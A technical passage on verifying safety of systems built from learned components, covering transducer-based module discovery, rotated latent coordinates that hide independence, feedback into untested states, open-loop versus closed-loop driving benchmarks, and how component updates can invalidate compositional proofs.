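For fixed inputs and outputs, each rule is a matrix of transitions between memory states. The combined matrix is the Kronecker product of the two rules' matrices, which contains every entry of one multiplied by every entry of the other. In the 100 × 100 gridworld from the first section, the horizontal and vertical components each have a 100 × 100 matrix for each action. Together these two matrices have 20,000 entries, while their Kronecker product has 100 million. A third transducer receives both positions and computes the reward.

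Splitting a model means recognising such a product when it arrives as one large object. The test is based on mutual information, written I[A; B | C], which measures how much B helps to predict A when C is already known. Boyd and colleagues define the intransducibility of a candidate module as the sum over all times t of

I[later outputs and memory; earlier inputs, outputs and memory | present memory, present and later inputs].

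If the module is a transducer, its current memory contains everything relevant from the past, so every term is 0. They also prove the converse, so the measure is 0 exactly when the module's inputs and memory are enough to generate its outputs.

The algorithm looks for the smallest set of outputs and memory variables that passes this test when all other observed variables are its inputs. It also checks that the remaining memory is enough to generate the remaining observations. It then splits off this set as a module and repeats the search on the rest.

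The paper's example is a solar-powered Mars rover, which it splits into modules by reasoning rather than by computing the measures from data. Navigation is split off first, because the camera image depends on the motor commands only through the rover's position. Battery and temperature must share a module, because the battery's efficiency depends on temperature and the heater needs battery power. The weather, which no command affects, forms another module.

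A second measure, acausality, needs only the observed variables. It is the sum over time of

I[past outputs; future inputs | past inputs].

If past outputs help to predict future inputs, the machine seems to need its inputs before they arrive, so it can't be a transducer driven by those inputs. If the sum is 0, some transducer can produce the outputs from the inputs.

Passing this test doesn't show that the inputs cause the outputs. Suppose a change in air pressure moves a barometer immediately and brings a storm one step later. Once past barometer readings are known, past storms don't help predict future readings, so the acausality is 0 and a transducer can generate the storms from the barometer readings. But moving the needle by hand wouldn't cause a storm. A module that passes may therefore match the world's statistics but not its mechanisms.

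Measured values are also never exactly 0. By Pinsker's inequality, if the mutual information is I nats (the natural-logarithm equivalent of bits), the average total variation error is at most √(I/2). A value of 0.0002 therefore allows an average error of up to 0.01. In the previous section, 20 factors needed errors of about 0.00001 each to keep the error over 50 steps below 1%. Guaranteeing errors that small with this inequality would require mutual information below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats, far too little to confirm from any realistic dataset. Even then, the limit would apply only to the average over the data.

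The search can require a lot of computation, since 20 observed variables have about a million subsets. Different ways of breaking ties can also give different modules. Boyd and colleagues note that the measures require probabilities over long histories, which may be intractable to compute, and they leave tests on trained models to future work.

### Feedback

The theory covers only feedforward networks, in which no output influences a later input, so it excludes closed loops. Suppose a sensor produces a random bit at each step, and a controller copies it as the next command. Each output then determines the next input, so the acausality grows by 1 bit per step. The test rules out the commands as a driver of the sensor's surroundings, although the acausality comes from the controller. The rover also has a closed loop, because its heating decisions at night depend on past voltage readings.

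Engineers could avoid that problem by recording data with commands chosen in advance, but parts of the world would still influence each other. In a convoy where every vehicle reacts to its neighbours, the algorithm would generally find a single module because it looks for exact one-way dependence. Engineers can still use small-gain conditions to verify the vehicles separately, since contracts need only a bound on mutual influence.

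*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends part of the theory to loops. Suppose an observer sees everything that two interacting agents send each other and keeps a probability distribution over their hidden states. If the hidden states start out independent, they remain independent given the observed exchange, because each new message provides information about the agents separately. With 100 hidden states per agent, the observer can keep two lists of 100 probabilities instead of one list of 10,000. In the previous section's ring of computers, by contrast, correlations build up because nobody observes all the influences.

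Some trained networks may already organise their predictions this way. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) proposes that transformers, the networks behind language models, represent independent parts of the world in perpendicular directions of their internal space. Ten parts with three states each would then require 20 dimensions, compared with 59,049 for the joint representation. *Beliefs in feedback* reports separable representations of two agents in transformers trained on their exchanges. Such results are evidence that a network has modules that correspond to the process that generated its data, but they don't bound a module's error on an unfamiliar history.

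### A large world model assembled from checked parts

The proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, described in the first section, requires a world model that covers everything relevant to safety. A model that broad would be easier to build and inspect if it consisted of parts with their own guarantees. ARIA, a British government research agency, supported work on transducers by Boyd and a co-author through its Safeguarded AI programme. They provide definitions, theorems and two algorithms for finding modules, but no trained world model with certified parts.

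The rover example shows where contracts would have to be added. On a clear day, when the battery and temperature are far from their limits, Boyd and colleagues reduce the world model to its navigation module, so that an agent can train in a much simpler simulator. At night, when the rover stands still, they keep only the weather, power and heat modules. Dropping the power module by day assumes that the battery can't run low, whatever the motors do.

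An assume-guarantee proof would make this assumption explicit. The navigation proof would assume that the voltage stays above a stated level, and the power module would have to guarantee that level for every permitted sequence of motor commands in daylight. If the power module is a learned model, its error bound has to cover all those sequences, including long climbs at full power that never occurred in the training data.

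## How entanglement between components breaks a compositional proof

Engineers could at least test the rover's power guarantee, because it would appear in a contract. No interface or contract describes entanglement, but it can make a premise of the proof false. The table groups the main kinds of entanglement by the premise they break.

| Kind of entanglement | Example | Premise it breaks |
|---|---|---|
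| Mixed coordinates | Each learned variable combines a car's position with its speed | The interface lists every way one component affects another |
| Feedback | A steering error leads to camera views that the test data lacked | Each assumption holds when the loop runs |
| Separate retraining | A detector relies on the old errors of a depth network that has since improved | Each contract describes the deployed component |
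| Joint training | One training run changes the perception network, the planner and the signals between them | The interface is complete, and each contract describes the deployed component |

Shared causes of error and strong physical coupling also link components, but engineers can write both into the contracts, as earlier sections explained.

### Coordinates that hide independence

Suppose that a system has two independent quantities. At each step, x shrinks to 0.9 times its value and y to 0.5 times. A learned model of this system need not store x and y themselves. It might store

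u = (x − y)/√2 and v = (x + y)/√2,

which describe the same state on axes turned by 45°. Substituting these into the dynamics gives

- u′ = 0.7u + 0.2v
- v′ = 0.2u + 0.7v

The dynamics matrix changes from diag(0.9, 0.5) to one with rows (0.7, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.7). The model's predictions are exactly as good as before, because u and v determine x and y. But each stored variable now seems to depend on the other, which hides the independence of x and y that would have allowed separate proofs.

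The change of coordinates also limits what separate contracts can express. If the system is safe when x and y are both between −1 and 1, the safe states form a square. In the new coordinates the condition is |u| + |v| ≤ √2, which separate limits on u and v cannot reproduce. The best pair of limits that admits only safe states, |u| ≤ 0.71 and |v| ≤ 0.71, covers half of the safe area.

Random disturbances cause a further problem. If independent disturbances act on x and y and keep the variance of each at 1, the disturbances to u and v have a correlation of about −0.6. A factored model of u and v would therefore be wrong even if each factor were exact.

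Small-gain conditions still prove that this pair is stable, since each row sums to 0.9, but they can fail with more variables. One example starts with four independent variables, three of which are multiplied by 0.9 at each step and the fourth by −0.9. After a suitable rotation of the axes, each new variable's next value is 0.45 times its own current value minus 0.45 times each of the other three. Small-gain conditions ignore the signs of these coefficients, and their absolute values sum to 1.8 for each variable, so the conditions can't prove stability. In the original coordinates, a one-line proof for each variable would be enough.

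*On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) generalizes the 45° example. If action a changes the true state z to Az + Ba plus noise, a model can store Qz instead of z, for any rotation or reflection Q. Its dynamics matrix is then QAQᵀ, and in the paper's Gaussian setting its prediction loss is the same as for a model that stores z.

An engineer could undo the rotation in the two-variable example by computing the matrix's eigenvectors, which identify the original axes because the two rates, 0.9 and 0.5, differ. If both rates were 0.9, the matrix would be the same on any axes, so the engineer could not recover the original ones from the dynamics.

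Some uses of a model don't need the original axes. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) prove in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* that planning with rotated variables gives the same plan at the same cost, as long as rotation doesn't change the cost function. A safety limit on one physical quantity, such as distance from the lane centre, doesn't meet that condition.

### What it takes to recover the variables

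A representation is disentangled if each of its variables corresponds to one independent factor in the world. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that no method can guarantee this from unlabelled observations alone. For any set of two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many transformations mix every factor with every other but leave their joint distribution unchanged. A world built on the original factors and a world built on the mixed ones therefore produce the same data. A method that receives only the data must give the same answer for both, so it is wrong about at least one.

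The team also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image datasets. The random seed and the training settings mattered more than the choice of method. Some of the models were good, but the team found no reliable way to identify them without labels.

The theorem does not rule out methods that use more than separate, unlabelled observations, or that assume something about the world. One such method, LeJEPA, predicts a learned summary of the next observation instead of its pixels and forces the summaries to follow a standard Gaussian distribution. Klindt and colleagues prove that LeJEPA recovers the true variables up to a rotation if those variables are Gaussian. They also prove that, among worlds with independent variables and steady, additive noise, the Gaussian is the only distribution for which this holds.

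The remaining rotation is the problem in the 45° example. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt et al., 2026) removes it using each variable's footprint, the set of observed values that the variable affects. Suppose one variable affects pixels 1 to 3 and another affects pixels 4 to 6, for a total of six dependencies. After a 45° rotation, each stored variable affects all six pixels, so there are twelve. The method searches for the rotation with the fewest dependencies. If no two footprints are identical and effects don't cancel exactly, this recovers the original variables, apart from their order and signs.

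On encoders trained from images, the method did as well as a rotation fitted using the true values. In a test where two variables had identical footprints, it recovered them as a pair but could not separate them, as the theory predicts. All the tests used simulated or rendered data.

The footprint condition may be hard to meet in traffic. A footprint includes every pixel that a variable ever affects, so two cars that could each appear anywhere in the image would have identical footprints. Engineers would first have to convert the image into measurements that each depend on fewer variables.

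Other methods recover the variables under different assumptions. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (2024) assumes that each action, or each past variable, affects only a few factors. *IADD-TR* (2026) relies on recordings in which the agent takes no action and on enough variety in states and actions. Any proof that treats the recovered variables as separate components must include the chosen method's assumptions among its premises.

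Recovery does not have to be perfect. If the axes in the first example were off by 5° instead of 45°, the coupling between the stored variables would be 0.035 instead of 0.2, which a small-gain proof can easily include. If engineers can measure the true state for a sample of observations, as they must to test a perception contract, they can also fit the rotation directly. This works for quantities that somebody has named and can measure, but a large world model may also depend on other quantities.

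### Feedback into untested states

A component may have accurate variables and still fail because the loop takes it to states it wasn't tested on. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed this in 2010 for systems that learn to imitate an expert. Suppose a learned driver makes a mistake on 1% of the steps in an expert's recorded journeys. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, it would average one mistake in a 100-step journey. But a mistake can take the car somewhere the expert never went, where the learned driver has had no practice. In the worst case, every later step is also a mistake, and the average rises to 37.

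More generally, if the error rate on the expert's journeys is ε, the expected number of mistakes in T steps is εT without this effect and can grow in proportion to εT² with it. The growth is quadratic only if the system does not recover from its mistakes, but in the earlier lane-keeping example, the effect of one bad estimate soon fades.

An inductive safety proof avoids this compounding if the perception network meets its contract in every state of the invariant. Testing the network only on ordinary journeys does not establish that it does. For example, if the invariant extends 1 metre from the lane centre but a human driver stays within 0.2 metres, recordings of the driving provide no evidence about how the network performs at 0.9 metres. The remedy is to test throughout the invariant, as Hsieh and colleagues did in simulation.

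Even covering every state doesn't account for new surroundings. Peper and colleagues point out that earlier work on perception contracts and probabilistic abstractions had not examined what happens when the image distribution changes. Their own check, described earlier, requires fresh data from the new surroundings.

Feedback also limits what a world model can learn. Suppose a car's position follows p′ = p + a, and the controller always chooses the action a = −0.5p. In every recorded step p′ = 0.5p, so a model that ignores the action fits the data perfectly. If engineers use this model to check a new controller that never steers, the model predicts that the car will return to the centre by itself.

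The usual remedy is to vary the actions while collecting data, because a controller that rarely departs from its usual actions produces poor data for verifying its successor. Zhang and colleagues show that errors in predicting the effect of untried actions can be inversely proportional to the variance of the recorded actions around the controller's usual choice. With a variance of 0.01, the mean squared error for an action one unit away from the usual one can be 100 times the error on the recorded data.

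Feedback can pass between systems that share no interface. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues) calls this a hidden feedback loop and gives the example of two investment companies whose trading models respond to each other through the market. Robotaxis from two companies could similarly affect each other at a junction. An update to one fleet might then falsify the other fleet's assumptions about traffic, even though nothing in the second fleet had changed.

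### Do open-loop scores predict driving?

Developers often score a driving network on recorded journeys because simulating the full loop is slow. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results on two benchmarks. NAVSIM scores a planned four-second trajectory against a recording, in which the other vehicles can't react. Bench2Drive has the system drive 220 short routes in a simulator with reactive traffic. Its driving score combines route completion with penalties for collisions, red lights and slow driving.

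The oldest kind of open-loop score, the distance between the planned trajectory and a human driver's, was nearly useless for predicting driving score. Among seven systems, the one with the smallest distance had the second-worst driving score. The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36, although its seven pairs of figures appear to give −0.14. Neither correlation differs significantly from zero.

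NAVSIM's scores did better on the eight systems with complete data:

| NAVSIM score | Rank correlation with the closed-loop driving score |
|---|---|
| All five measures combined | 0.90 |
| Progress along the route | 0.83 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.71 |
| Time to collision | 0.59 |
| No at-fault collision | 0.45 |

The samples are small, and all eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on collisions, which leaves little variation to correlate with the driving score. The driving score also rewards progress. SafeDrive had the best collision score but came fifth in closed-loop driving, which Wang and colleagues attribute to penalties for slowness. The low correlation therefore doesn't show that open-loop collision scores fail to predict collisions.

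*iPad* (2025) compared 20 saved versions of one driving model and found that those with better open-loop collision scores tended to drive worse in closed-loop tests. The paper suggests this is because recorded vehicles keep to their original paths whatever the tested car does, whereas real vehicles would respond.

These scores are all for planned trajectories. There is less evidence about perception scores, but a score for perception alone could not have predicted the results of Miao and colleagues' experiments, where safety depended heavily on the controller. Open-loop scores are useful for choosing which systems to test further, but a safety proof needs a condition that guarantees the property, which a correlation does not provide.

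### When an improvement makes the system worse

Replacing a component with a more accurate one can harm the system even if engineers retrain everything that depends on it. Wu, Guo and colleagues demonstrated this in *Fixes That Fail* (2021) on a system that detects cars and pedestrians with a pair of cameras. A depth network estimates disparity, the shift in a point's position between the two images, which is larger for nearby points. A fixed calculation converts the disparities into a cloud of points in space, and separate networks use the cloud and the images to find cars and pedestrians.

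The team replaced the depth network with one trained to minimise a different error, then retrained the detectors on its output. The table gives the 3D average precision of two detector designs (higher is better).

| | Old depth network | New depth network | Perfect depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average disparity error | 1.28 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 | 55.46 |
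| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 | 62.16 |

Perfect depth would have greatly improved every detector, so the problem was which errors the new network removed. It reduced disparity error from 1.32 to 1.21 within 20 metres but increased it from about 1.11 to 1.20 beyond that, where most of the cars were.

The pedestrian result has a different cause, because the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where depth had improved. The detectors had also trained on distant pedestrians, whose outlines were now noisier, which seems to have made it harder to learn what any pedestrian looks like. When the detectors were trained only on nearby pedestrians, the new depth network improved both detectors' scores, from 30.53 to 34.20 and from 44.10 to 46.14.

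The new network does not refine the old one in the contract sense, because its error on distant points is higher, even though its average error is lower. Checking it against a contract with separate error limits for near and distant points would have revealed the problem before anyone retrained a detector.

Wu and colleagues also describe systems in which the errors of two components cancel. Suppose that one distance sensor reads 1 metre too high and another 1 metre too low, and that a controller averages them. The average is correct until the first sensor is fixed, and then it is half a metre too low. This invalidates a safety case based on the measured accuracy of the average, but not a proof based on separate contracts. If each contract limits its sensor's error to 1 metre, the average is also off by at most 1 metre, before and after the fix. This bound is looser than the accuracy measured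 before the fix because it doesn't rely on the errors cancelling.

Sculley and colleagues summarise such effects as "Changing Anything Changes Everything", which covers changes to training settings and data selection as well as to inputs. One of their examples is a signal with a calibration error that a later model has learned to correct. If a network reports distances 10% too short, the next component learns to multiply them by 1.11. When somebody fixes the network, that component still multiplies by 1.11, so a car 36 metres ahead appears to be about 40 metres away.

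Testing each change on its own can also miss failures that appear only when changes are combined. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) describes a system that detects faked medical images and updates itself in rounds. In one run it accepted seven changes at once, each of them safe individually. Together they reversed the balance between its two kinds of error, so that it recognised 94% of real images but only 72% of fakes. Ten further rounds did not correct this.

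### Joint training and the cost of a fixed interface

Joint training addresses some of these failures. If error signals pass from the detectors back to the depth network, the network can learn to give weight to distant cars. But Wu and colleagues warn that joint training is not a complete solution, because components that share a network can need different things from it. In their system, car detection depends mainly on distant points and the pedestrian test on near ones.

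Joint training complicates verification because, as the first section explains, the signals between components need not keep a stable meaning. Engineers can prevent this by fixing the interface, for example as a list of objects with positions and speeds, but the planner then loses whatever the list leaves out. In the literature review *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, Kapse (2026) notes that object detectors typically output only a box and a class label, without the context of the scene. A box labelled "pedestrian" doesn't show whether the person is looking at the road.

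Recent driving models are designed to address the same complaint about learned interfaces. According to *MOJITO* (2026), most end-to-end systems still compress the scene into a summary before planning, so the planner cannot look up details that turn out to matter. *Perception in Plan* (2025) builds perception into the planning process instead of improving the two separately. Both designs remove the boundary between perception and planning, where a perception contract would apply.

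It is unknown how much a fixed interface reduces driving performance. Kapse finds a lack of studies that directly compare modular and end-to-end systems, and of shared benchmarks for doing so. The closed-loop figures that Wang and colleagues collected don't allow this comparison, because the eight systems with complete data are all end-to-end. Their driving scores range from 45.81 for UniAD to 89.15 for SparseDriveV2. Since end-to-end systems alone differ by as much as 43 points, comparing one of them with one modular system would reveal little about the effect of the interface. A fair experiment would train the same architecture twice on the same data, once with a fixed interface and once without, and then test both in closed loop.

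In principle, a fixed interface can't improve the best achievable planner, because it only removes information. It might still help when training data is limited, since the planner has less to learn. So whether it helps or hurts in practice is also an open question.

Some designs avoid this choice. Waymo's driver, described in the first section, passes learned signals between its components but also outputs explicit objects and road maps for safety checks. A proof could then cover the checking layer alone, and the fixed interface would reduce performance only when the check blocked a good trajectory. But the planner and the list of objects both depend on the same encoder. If the encoder misses a pedestrian, the planner may choose a dangerous trajectory and the check may approve it.

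### Keeping a proof valid after a change

The simplest protection is to freeze a component, so that its contract and the proof behind it stay valid. Sculley and colleagues describe frozen copies of signals as common practice but report no measurements of how well they work. A frozen copy becomes outdated as the world changes, and a company may have to maintain several versions for different users.

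A wider contract lets a component change within limits. In the example of the miscalibrated distances, engineers could require readings within 15% of the truth and prove the car safe for all of them. The old network and the corrected one would both qualify. But the next component still multiplies each reading by 1.11, so the proof would have to cover distances overstated by up to 28%, and the car would need to leave longer gaps. Perception contracts already work this way, but researchers have tested them mostly in simulation and with a fixed network. Those tests didn't measure how many successive retrainings a network could undergo and still meet a realistic contract.

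Narrowing the interface aims to make the outputs of successive versions more alike. Wu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, calibrating a model's outputs or whitening them (rescaling and recombining the variables so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance). Whitening would not be enough for a world model, because a rotated copy of a whitened representation is also whitened. Two training runs could therefore pass the same interface check, with the same prediction loss, while storing the state on different axes.

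Verifying again after each change is the best-tested approach for small controllers, and the Vehicle tool enforces it in Agda and Rocq. For a camera network, engineers have to remeasure conformance instead, and run-time monitors can detect some of the remaining violations.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) sets out three conditions that a new version of a component should meet before engineers can skip verifying the whole system again. The new version has to meet the old contract. The interface has to keep its meaning, including units, coordinate systems, uncertainty and how to report something unknown. Every translation between representations has to preserve the facts that later reasoning relies on. For example, if a perception network estimates that a car is between 14 and 25 metres away and the translation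 passes on only "20 metres", the output has the right format, but a braking proof that needs the lower limit no longer applies.

The rotated model shows why the last check matters. A translation that computes x as (u + v)/√2 is correct for the first training run. If the next run turns the stored axes by another 45°, the same formula returns (x − y)/√2, and the model's prediction accuracy does not reveal the error. Comparing the translated value with measured positions would reveal it quickly. Checking translations is still a proposal, as the paper by Zheng and colleagues is a research agenda and includes no experiment that tests it.
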